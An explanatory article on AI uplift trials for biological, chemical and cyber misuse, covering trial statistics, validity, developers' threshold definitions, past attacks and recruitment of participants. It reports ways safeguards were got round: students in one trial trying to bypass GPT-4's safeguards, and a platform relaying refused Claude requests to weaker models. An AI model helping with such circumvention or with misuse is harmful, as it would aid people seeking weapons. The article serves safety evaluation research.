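# Paid participants in studies of AI uplift, and whether they represent real users

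## What is an uplift study, and when does its result apply to other people?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI assistant changes people's performance at a task, usually one connected with serious harm, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into a computer network. Researchers give the assistant to some participants, give similar participants only existing tools such as web search, and compare the results. The difference in performance is the uplift. AI developers and governments use these results to judge how dangerous a model is, including whether it has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards.

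The comparison with existing tools matters because a chatbot that recites a textbook accurately may add nothing for a person who already has the textbook. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains beyond what conventional tools provide. Uplift can be positive, zero or negative, but the word suggests an improvement. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, avoids "uplift" as a main term and prefers the neutral "treatment effect".

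### Why test people as well as models

Testing the model alone is cheaper and faster. A benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to the model and scores the answers, often automatically. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from the model any way they can. Neither method involves a person trying to complete a task. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-team exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a user could act on it. The exercises also rarely establish what the same user could have done with a search engine.

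Benchmarks have a different weakness. Experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert who gets a wrong answer from a model can often spot it and ask again. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, suggest that novices may not know enough to phrase questions that way or to spot wrong answers. They ran a laboratory trial with models chosen for their high scores on biology benchmarks, and people with access to the models did not do significantly better on the main outcome than people without it. Some of the models' ability went unused, since 40% of the participants with AI access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

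Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone, as well as people alone and people with AI, because this shows whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on the model's output. A team can also easily rerun a benchmark on a new model, whereas a new trial with people needs new participants and may take months.

### How a trial runs

The trial by Hong and colleagues, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, followed the usual steps. The team advertised at Boston-area universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. It accepted adults who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. All 153 participants gave written consent and took a four-hour introduction to using AI models.

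A computer program run by an independent statistician then randomly assigned the participants to two groups, which researchers call arms. It put 77 people in the AI arm and 76 in the internet-only arm, also known as the control arm. Both arms could search the web. The AI arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. The team blocked AI tools on the control arm's devices and network.

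No ethics board would let participants make a weapon, so researchers set a proxy task, which is a safe task that draws on abilities the harmful one would also need. In this trial, the proxy was five laboratory exercises that together model the work of building a virus. Participants worked on them without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They handed in samples under code names, and staff shuffled the samples from both arms before measuring them, so scorers could not tell who had used AI.

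What remains is the comparison, and there are two common ways to express it. Suppose that each arm has 100 people, and that 10 succeed with the internet only and 15 succeed with AI. The risk ratio is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the control arm:

15% ÷ 10% = 1.5

The percentage-point difference is the first rate minus the second:

15% − 10% = 5 percentage points

The term "risk" comes from medicine, where researchers often count illnesses or deaths, but here it means the rate of success. A risk ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio below 1 means that the AI arm did worse. The same ratio can go with a small or large difference between the two rates. If the rates had been 40% and 60%, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the difference would be 20 points, so far more additional people would be able to do the task.

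The ratio is also undefined when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating that case as infinite uplift and as a warning that the model lets people do something they could not do before. This seems reasonable when the true success rate without AI is zero. Small studies call for caution, though, because a few dozen participants can all fail even when the true rate is low but above zero.

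In the actual trial, 4 of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the core sequence of exercises, compared with 5 of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, and the difference was about −1.4 percentage points. But so few people finished that the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half. Finding no significant difference here is therefore far from showing that there was no uplift.

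### Random assignment and its limit

People differ in patience, dexterity, prior knowledge and other traits that affect whether they succeed. If participants could choose their own arm, keen users of AI might all pick the AI arm, and the comparison would mix the effect of the assistant with the effect of being a keen user. Random assignment prevents this by spreading such differences evenly across the arms on average, including differences that nobody thought to measure. Athey and Imbens (2016) write in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* that the comparison between treated and untreated people is free of selection bias because the researcher controls who gets the treatment.

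The lottery, however, only begins once people have volunteered. It makes the two arms resemble each other, and it has no bearing on whether either arm resembles anyone outside the study. Athey and Imbens trace the problem to informed consent. Participants must agree to take part, and nothing guarantees that those who agree are like those who do not. (They add that studies without random assignment are no better off in this respect, so this is no argument for giving up on trials.)

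How much an unusual sample matters depends on whether the effect differs between people. If an AI assistant raised everybody's chance of success by exactly 5 percentage points, a study of any group of volunteers would give the right answer. A characteristic that changes the size of the effect is called a moderator. Plausible moderators here include prior scientific training and skill at getting useful help from AI. The result will be off if the sample differs from the people of interest on a moderator, but not if it differs only in other ways. Researchers who know how the two groups differ can sometimes correct the result by reweighting.

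Whether a result applies to other people also depends on how the effect is measured. If AI multiplied everyone's chance of success by 1.5, the risk ratio would be the same in any population, but the percentage-point difference would be 5 points in a group where 10% would succeed without AI and 0.5 points in a group where 1% would.

### Four kinds of validity

The standard vocabulary for these questions comes from Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of their textbook on experiments. By validity they mean the approximate truth of an inference. It belongs to the conclusion that somebody draws and not to the study itself, so one trial can support one conclusion well and another badly. They distinguish four kinds:

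- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the treatment and the outcome really vary together, and how strongly.
- Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused that variation.
- Construct validity concerns whether the particular people, tasks and scores in a study deserve the general names that researchers give them.
- External validity concerns whether the causal relationship holds across other people, settings, treatments and measurements.

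In the Cambridge trial, random assignment and blind scoring give good reason to trust internal validity. Statistical conclusion validity is weak because there were only a handful of completions. Calling the mostly undergraduate group "novice actors" raises a question of construct validity, because in biosecurity the phrase suggests people with bad intentions.

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term "external validity" in 1957. He later explained that the prestige of randomized experiments in the 1950s had given students the false impression that randomization dealt with every threat to validity, and that he wanted a name for the threats it did not address. Shadish and colleagues note that randomizing often helps internal validity while hampering external validity. For example, Hong and colleagues had to exclude anyone who refused to be randomly assigned or to follow the laboratory's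 rules, and a person planning an attack might well refuse both.

An uplift study measures performance at a task, so its external validity depends on whether the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and treatments. The same trial illustrates all four.

In the study by Hong and colleagues, 81% of the participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. It is unclear whether AI would have the same effect on someone who meant to do harm. Participants practised separate exercises and did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with fixed hours and no outside help, whereas an attacker might have worse equipment but more time and a knowledgeable friend. The treatment was a particular set of mid-2025 models plus four hours of training, and both the models and people's skill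 with them have advanced since. The researchers caution against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case.

*External Validity* (2015), a paper on carrying results from one population to another, quotes a stricter definition from the economist Charles Manski, which requires the outcomes in the treatment group to match those that a real programme would produce. By that standard, both the gap between the arms and the success rate in the AI arm would have to hold among attackers. Hardly anyone would claim this for an uplift study, but the standard is relevant because the danger depends on how many attackers would succeed, not only on the ratio of success rates between the arms.

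### A population that nobody can sample

Researchers can make a task longer, use a less well-equipped laboratory or repeat a trial with a newer model, but it is harder to find participants who represent the target population. This is the group that the study's result should inform a decision about. In most fields, researchers can reach this group directly. To learn how nurses would respond to a new tool, for example, they can draw names at random from a register of nurses, or at least compare volunteers with the register and adjust for the differences.

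None of this is available for would-be attackers. They are so rare that a random sample of several thousand people would probably contain none. They hide, so no register exists to sample from or compare against. A research team also could not lawfully seek out people planning an attack and help them practise.

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run uplift studies or were running them. The paper reports that in many safety studies the people of greatest interest are "not directly recruitable at all". Researchers instead recruit students, professionals or experts in the field, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries. Of the 16 studies that came up in the interviews, seven dealt in some way with worst-case misuse, and most of the 16 relied on convenience samples, meaning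 participants chosen because they were easy to reach. Unlike attackers, some people are hard to recruit only because of cost. One practitioner had studied law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

Later events don't provide the missing check either, whereas an election reveals a pollster's skewed sample. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared 527 non-experts who wrote chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack plans with or without a model's help. Specialists rated how likely the plans were to work, but nobody carried them out. The authors treat this gap between plan and deed as unavoidable in research of this kind.

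Gupta and colleagues asked participants to play a would-be attacker and, to help them think like one, gave them a profile of about a page describing a fictional person's life history, radicalisation and motives. In other experiments on AI and harm, participants take the victim's role. They read a persuasive message or a fraudulent email, and the researchers record whether they change their minds or click on the link. Representativeness is a milder problem in these experiments, because almost anyone can be targeted by propaganda or fraud. The recruits already belong to the population being studied, even if they are not typical of it, and the researchers can lawfully recruit a broader sample. A student who plays an attacker is almost certainly not one, so any claim about attackers based on that student's performance needs a further argument, either that the differences between students and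 attackers do not change the effect of AI or that they change it in a known direction.

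## Which people are these studies meant to represent?

A student in an uplift trial might represent a chemistry graduate working alone, a sect with its own laboratory, or a government scientist. An assistant that helps one of these may be useless to another, so a study's result means little until somebody decides which of them the student represents. AI developers' safety policies are the obvious guide, because they set out whom a model must not help too much. Past attacks and recorded misuse of AI models also provide evidence about who attackers are, but neither matches the policies very well.

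### The people whom safety policies describe

Companies often change this wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, its fifth version that year, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The OpenAI wording given here comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called the Framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company said it was rewriting the Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels it describes. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed new requirements such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. OpenAI's definitions may therefore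 change soon.

All three developers define their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons partly by the people a model would help.

| Threshold | People the model would help | Baseline for comparison | Sample the wording calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree | None given | Science and engineering graduates, alone and in small teams |
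| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Funded teams that include people with recent doctorates |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | People with some training in biology or chemistry |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert (or nobody, if the model can run the whole process through equipment) | None given | Working specialists |
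| Google DeepMind, critical and tracked levels | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | People with modest means and any level of training |

OpenAI defines a "novice" as someone with a relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with a degree. A study that recruits from the general public tests people with less training than either company describes, so finding that AI does not help them would not settle whether a model has reached either company's threshold. The Cambridge trial by Hong and colleagues came closer, with mostly undergraduate participants, but most of them had not finished the degree in Anthropic's example, and some of those from outside biology may have lacked the relevant background OpenAI requires.

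Anthropic's wording also covers groups, whereas the Cambridge participants had no outside help. To test groups, researchers would have to assign whole teams to each arm, which is expensive. A trial with 76 teams of four in each arm would need 608 participants to produce 152 independent attempts, about as many as the Cambridge trial had with 153 participants.

The threshold for novel weapons calls for a different experiment. Anthropic asks whether a model can replace scarce expertise, so that a team no longer needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. Its footnotes describe a programme with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top international programmes. The natural test would compare teams that have the model with teams that have the specialist, and perhaps with teams that have neither. Finding enough specialists would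 be hard, and most researchers could not afford a realistic budget. In practice, a study could only test parts of the work, such as written design tasks with safe subject matter.

This threshold has also changed. According to its published change history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and in May it revised the threshold for novel weapons to better match the threat the company was worried about. The current wording refers to a well-resourced team and no longer mentions a state. A study designed in 2025 around the staff of government laboratories would therefore have answered a slightly different question from one designed now.

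Google DeepMind classifies attackers by their resources, and its threshold does not mention training, so a doctoral student and a shopkeeper with equally little money might both fit. The threshold depends on whether help to such people produces "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends at least on how many people try, how much AI changes their chance of success, and how much damage a success does. A trial can address only the change in the chance of success. To estimate the other factors for one of its models, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* drew on public literature, case studies, surveys of experts and the judgement of the company's own staff. The company describes the resulting estimates as highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking.

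Researchers who study cyberattacks get less guidance. OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can automate, such as a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target, and doesn't specify a human user. Google DeepMind's threshold is whether a model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm, but it doesn't specify who receives that help. Researchers could therefore recruit either professional hackers or computing students and claim to address that threshold.

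The biological and chemical thresholds describe people by their training or means, and almost any law-abiding graduate fits the description as well as a murderous one does. A notice at a university will therefore reach people who match it. But the danger OpenAI associates with its High threshold is that non-state groups will carry out biological or chemical terrorism more often. That danger depends on the graduates who would actually attack, and they may differ from other graduates in persistence, money, friends and much else.

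### The people who have carried out attacks

Very few people outside governments have ever used a biological or chemical weapon, and the best-known cases have little in common.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members and ample money. A former doctoral student from Kyoto University led its biological work, and its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry. In the early 1990s the sect repeatedly tried to spread biological agents, with no known casualties, in part because it had worked with a harmless strain. But its nerve gas attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about twenty people and injured many more. The sect falls between Anthropic's two thresholds because its scientists had more than basic training and it had the money of a well-resourced team, but it was trying to make weapons that other people had made before.

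The followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in Oregon, had much simpler aims. In September 1984, some of them contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants with salmonella, hoping to keep other residents from voting in a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a forum post, lists it first among its examples of rogue actors. A nurse who ran the commune's medical services played a central part, and the commune had its own clinical laboratory. These people had relevant basic training of the sort that OpenAI describes. But they chose an agent that causes food poisoning, and it is doubtful whether their attack would count as the severe harm that the policies are about.

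Letters containing anthrax killed five people and made 17 others ill in the United States in 2001. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years at an army laboratory, had sent them and had acted alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If the Justice Department was right, the most skilled attacker on this short list was a specialist with access to a government laboratory, who had little need for a chatbot's help with the basics.

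Other lone attackers have ranged widely in skill. In 1996 a Dallas hospital laboratory worker, who knew how to handle bacteria, gave about a dozen colleagues dysentery by contaminating pastries. In 2013 a Mississippi martial arts instructor with no comparable training mailed letters containing a crude form of the poison ricin to President Obama and two other officials, but harmed nobody.

There are too few cases to estimate with useful accuracy what share of attackers are graduates, are rich or work in groups. One more well-funded sect would change the estimates considerably. The list is also selective, because a person who bought some equipment, got nowhere and gave up may never have been noticed. The cases do show that attackers vary widely and that several had things most study participants lack, such as colleagues, money, years of time or access to a working laboratory.

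History is also a limited guide to choosing a sample because all these people acted before AI assistants existed. They thought an attack worth attempting with the tools of their day, but uplift matters at least as much for people whom the difficulty used to put off. *How to solve AI biosecurity* quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" capable of a large biological attack. If he is right, the next attackers may on average have less training than past ones, and a sample modelled on Aum Shinrikyo would be out of date.

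### The people whom AI developers have caught

AI developers also publish reports on people who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) covers a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent; a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud; and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at a few decision points.

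The known users in cyber misuse range from near-beginners to state intelligence operators. Anthropic told reporters in September 2026 that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that even lone individuals can now pose threats that were impossible a year earlier, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*. Computing students might be reasonable stand-ins for the ransomware seller, at least in technical skill, but they would be poor stand-ins for the espionage group.

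Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological misuse. The people involved in those five cases were working scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, and Anthropic withheld their identities. The cases concerned viruses and toxins, and none of the published accounts describes a beginner trying to follow a recipe.

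Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes two of these cases. In one, somebody asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic found a link to a military research institute. In the other, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Both projects were dual-use, meaning the same research could serve medicine or weapons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* adds that requests had come through a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

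The evidence doesn't show that the real users are state scientists and that trials with students are a waste of time. The first reason is that the scientists' intent is unknown. Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm", so some or all of them may have been doing legitimate research. They had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, which is suspicious, but a scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service has an innocent reason to hide the location. If none of these scientists meant harm, they are no more a sample of attackers than the Cambridge students were.

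The other reason is selection. A developer sees only the activity on its own services that its filters and investigators detect. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, far more than the published case studies cover. But it had banned all of them, so the analysis cannot include people whose misuse went undetected. For the September 2026 report, the company chose what it called "the most notable and novel threat activity", so routine cases had little chance of appearing.

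If a developer catches some groups of misusers more often than others, its known cases can misrepresent who misuses the model. Suppose 100 people misuse a model for biology, 90 of them beginners and 10 scientists. If the developer catches 10% of the beginners and half of the scientists, it will know of 9 beginners and 5 scientists, so scientists will make up 36% of the known cases when their true share is 10%. If it instead catches half of the beginners and 10% of the scientists, it will know of 45 beginners and one scientist, so scientists will make up about 2% of the known cases.

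Nobody outside the companies knows which of these is closer to the truth, and the companies may not know either. A scientist who sends thousands of messages gives investigators plenty to notice, but a scientist's questions also resemble ordinary research. A beginner may ask so bluntly that the model refuses, and may then give up without ever becoming a case study.

The file doesn't capture everything done by the people in it. Singh reports that the platform in the grant application case took requests that Claude had refused and sent them to other AI models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator later came back under new identities. Developers have no record of people who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

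These reports also have no control arm, so they can't show what the same person would have managed without AI. But they can help check whether a study has left out a kind of person known to exist. Biology studies that recruit only novices have left out trained scientists with institutional support, and this is true whatever the people in the five reported cases intended.

### Three effects that a study could measure

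Much of the confusion about representativeness comes from treating uplift as one number. A study could estimate the average percentage-point gain among novices, the average gain among people who would attempt an attack, or the gain for the most capable of those people.

The invented figures below show that these can differ. They cover everyone who would attempt some attack and assume that the novices among them gain exactly as much as other novices would.

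| People who would try | Share | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 80% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1 point |
| People with laboratory training | 15% | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Expert teams | 5% | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

The average novice gains 1 percentage point and the most capable gain 2. To find the average over everyone who would try, each gain is weighted by the group's share:

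(0.80 × 1) + (0.15 × 10) + (0.05 × 2) = 2.4 percentage points

So 100 attempts would produce about 2.4 more successes with AI than without it. The real figures are unknown, and other figures could put the three answers in a different order. In this example, a perfect trial of novices would find a difference of 1 point, which correctly answers the first question but not the other two.

Each target needs its own sample. The average novice is the easiest to sample because novices are plentiful and mostly harmless. A good random sample of graduates with basic training would be enough. Read literally, OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also refer to the effect on the average novice. The average over people who would try is closest to what Google DeepMind needs for its estimate of expected harm. Calculating it requires knowing the mix of attackers (the column of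 shares in the table), which can't be determined from the historical cases or the misuse reports. A research team could instead measure the gain separately for novices, trained people and experts, and publish all three results so that readers can apply the mix they believe is right.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons and OpenAI's Critical threshold concern the most capable attackers. An average over volunteers reveals little about such people, however many volunteers there are. A better approach is to find a few exceptionally able teams, give them time and money, and see how far they get. One success would prove that the task can be done with AI. A failure would prove less, because a more able team might exist. In either case, showing whether the model helped would require a comparison without AI. Convenience samples were common among the studies that Paskov and colleagues heard about,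 so some of the studies on worst-case misuse probably tried to learn about exceptional people from ordinary ones.

The second target, the people who would try an attack, is not a fixed group, because an assistant that makes an attack look feasible may tempt people who would otherwise never have started. In the table, that would mean more attempts as well as a higher chance of success in each. OpenAI's description of the danger covers this effect, since it refers to how often attacks happen. A randomized trial does not measure it, whoever takes part, because the researchers ask everyone in both arms to attempt the task.

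## Who has taken part, and how were they recruited and paid?

Researchers have mostly recruited participants for uplift studies from their own colleagues, from contractors and specialists they could vet, or through notices at universities or online. Most of the published studies concern biology, and the early ones were small. In a 2023 classroom exercise, about three groups of non-scientists got chatbots to produce biological information with both peaceful and harmful uses, but Gupta and colleagues note that the exercise had no control arm.

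Controlled studies followed in 2024. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 biologists and students, and the research institute RAND published an exercise with 15 teams. Meta tested volunteers from inside the company. Anthropic has run a series of trials, several of which appear in its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It hired contractors for at least one, according to *Human uplift trials* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) drew on employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Studies from 2026 include the Cambridge trial by Hong and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026)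 from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and Gupta and colleagues' study for Amazon.

In the table, "not disclosed" means the team's own account omits that detail. For RAND, Meta, Los Alamos and two of the Anthropic trials, some details come from reviews by Gupta and colleagues and by Vaccaro and colleagues. "Not listed" means those reviews omit the detail.

| Study | Task | Who took part | Pay | Time per person | Result |
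|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written research on biological threats | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Paid | Up to 5 hours | Small gains, not significant |
| RAND, 2024 | Written plans for a biological attack | 15 teams of several types | Not listed | Up to 80 hours | No significant difference |
| Meta, 2024 | Cybersecurity challenge | 62 volunteers from inside the company | Not listed | Not listed | No significant difference |
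| Anthropic, 2024 (Claude 3) | Questions about CBRN risks | 30 experts | Not listed | Not listed | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2024 (laboratory pilot) | Basic laboratory work | 8 people, source not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 (virus trial) | Acquiring an infectious virus | 24 people | Not listed | Not listed | No significant difference |
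| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude 4) | Written plans for acquiring a biological weapon | Groups of 8–10 contractors | Paid | Up to 2 days | Scores 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025 | Basic laboratory work | 10 employees with no laboratory experience | Not listed | Not listed | Trend in favour of AI, too few people to test |
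| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Laboratory exercises | 153 novices, through advertisements | Paid | Up to 39 four-hour sessions | No significant difference on the main outcome |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | Written and computer tasks in biology | 57 novices in two cohorts | Paid | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 4.2 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Written CBRN attack plans | 527 non-experts, mainly through universities and social media | Not disclosed | 6 hours, or 10 for one group | Material gain for radiological weapons only |

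Pay is "not disclosed" in two of the eleven rows and "not listed" in another five. Gupta and colleagues describe their invitations, vetting and scoring at length but give no pay figure. OpenAI lists compensation among the main expenses of its trial but doesn't say there how much it paid. Without pay figures, it is hard to judge who would have found the offer attractive, since $15 an hour and $150 an hour will draw different people to the same notice.

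Reviews don't always agree on the basic facts. Vaccaro and colleagues list the sample size of the Claude 4 planning trial as not provided, but the Future of Life Institute and Gupta and colleagues both report groups of 8 to 10. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the documents companies publish with their models often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise.

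### Experts, students and teams

To test whether GPT-4 helped people find information about biological threats, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet, so each of the four arms had 25 people.

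All participants had to be US citizens or permanent residents, pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. They also took training in dual-use research, confidentiality and the use of language models. The experts worked at a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones and a proctor watched their screens.

These precautions affected the experiment as well as the sample. OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'.

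On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. It is tempting to conclude that experts get more out of AI, but they also had the more compliant model, and the trial cannot separate the two explanations. Neither gain was significant after a correction for the large number of tests. (OpenAI adds that a single test of total accuracy, without the correction, would have given a significant difference.)

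The student cohort was also less typical than OpenAI had intended. The students' median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than the company had expected. OpenAI attributed this to how it recruited them and declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

RAND's exercise, which used models from the summer of 2023, had fewer but much longer attempts. Teams had up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack, with up to 80 hours of work per member, which is more realistic than a five-hour session. But each team produced one plan, so the comparison rested on 15 plans, with four to six in each condition. Gupta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.64 for the difference in the plans' viability. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

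Newer models have long since replaced those in both studies, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Later studies have chosen participants in many of the same ways.

### Staff and contractors

Companies can usually recruit their own employees most easily. All 62 of Meta's employee volunteers attempted the cybersecurity challenge both with and without AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues classify as a within-subjects design. This makes good use of a small pool, because each person serves as their own comparison. But if people work without AI first and with AI second, some of any improvement may come from practice. Technology company employees are also likely to be more comfortable with software than most people, which makes them doubtful stand-ins for beginners. Meta ran a second study, on planning chemical or biological attacks, for which Vaccaro and colleagues list no sample size.

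Researchers can hire suitable participants for some cyber studies on the open market. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of whether AI helps programmers repair security flaws, recruits freelance developers through the hiring platform Upwork. It aims for 60 valid participants, pays a fixed amount whatever the outcome, and excludes anyone who fails both training exercises. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) had 34 people from varied backgrounds look for fraudulent emails and 24 others look for network intrusions. The second group were cybersecurity students and researchers, none of them professional analysts.

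Both studies concern defence, so a freelance developer repairing code is doing a version of the real job. In a study of attack, the same freelancer would only be standing in for a real attacker. One practitioner running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that making the tasks realistic enough for such "proxy attackers" was also a big challenge.

In 2024 Anthropic tested 30 experts, ten in each of three groups, on questions about CBRN risks. That year it also ran a laboratory pilot with eight people, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. It saw no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well.

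Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that protocols leave out, might be less of an obstacle than many people think. But if the eight participants were unusually able or had done laboratory work before, their success is weak evidence about ordinary novices. The company acknowledges that the experiment was very small and the protocols fairly basic. Strong performance in the control arm also leaves little room for an assistant to improve results.

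For the Claude 4 planning trial, Anthropic used contractors from SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply people for AI work. The contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Vaccaro and colleagues list a significant uplift ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 and a non-significant ratio of 1.7 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

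A gain of 70% can fail to reach significance because the groups were so small. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation gives the smallest true difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations

Here n is the number of people in each group, and the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. With nine people per group, the true difference has to be about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of research on human performance. It has to be about 0.8 with 25 people, as in each of OpenAI's groups, and about 0.4 with 100.

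Small groups also make estimates unstable. Vaccaro and colleagues list two ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the planning task, 2.1 from Anthropic's report on that model and 1.5 from the later report on Claude 4. Chance, different participants or changes to the trial could each explain the gap.

More recently, Anthropic has tested specialists. Its November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 gave an uplift of 1.97 for participants with PhDs on a virus reconstruction task. Its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview covered tests with 33 PhD-level biologists. Average scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, and even the best plans were not fully viable. Specialists suit the company's threshold for novel weapons better than its threshold for known ones.

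Governments also take an interest in uplift studies. Paskov and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute as one interested public body, and Anthropic has worked with the institute on testing models before release. Government teams may have an advantage in choosing participants because, as Anthropic points out, they know things about the plans and intentions of threat actors that companies don't. An agency that knew what training and resources real plotters had could at least look for recruits with similar training and resources.

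### How Amazon chose 527 people from 7,000

Gupta and colleagues recruited on a much larger scale, through professors and other specialists, student and faculty mailing lists, and social media. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 became usable participants, at most about one in thirteen of those invited. These participants may differ from everyone else in their interest in the subject, free time or need for money, besides the differences the researchers screened for.

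The team asked registrants about their citizenship, age, affiliations, studies and experience with language models, then checked each registrant by hand. It set a minimum and a maximum level of training for each kind of weapon except nuclear, which had no minimum because introductory courses teach little about weapons design and the nuclear task was mostly about smuggling. Biology participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but could not have completed a major or minor in the field. The team also tried to spread people with different levels of AI experience evenly across the groups.

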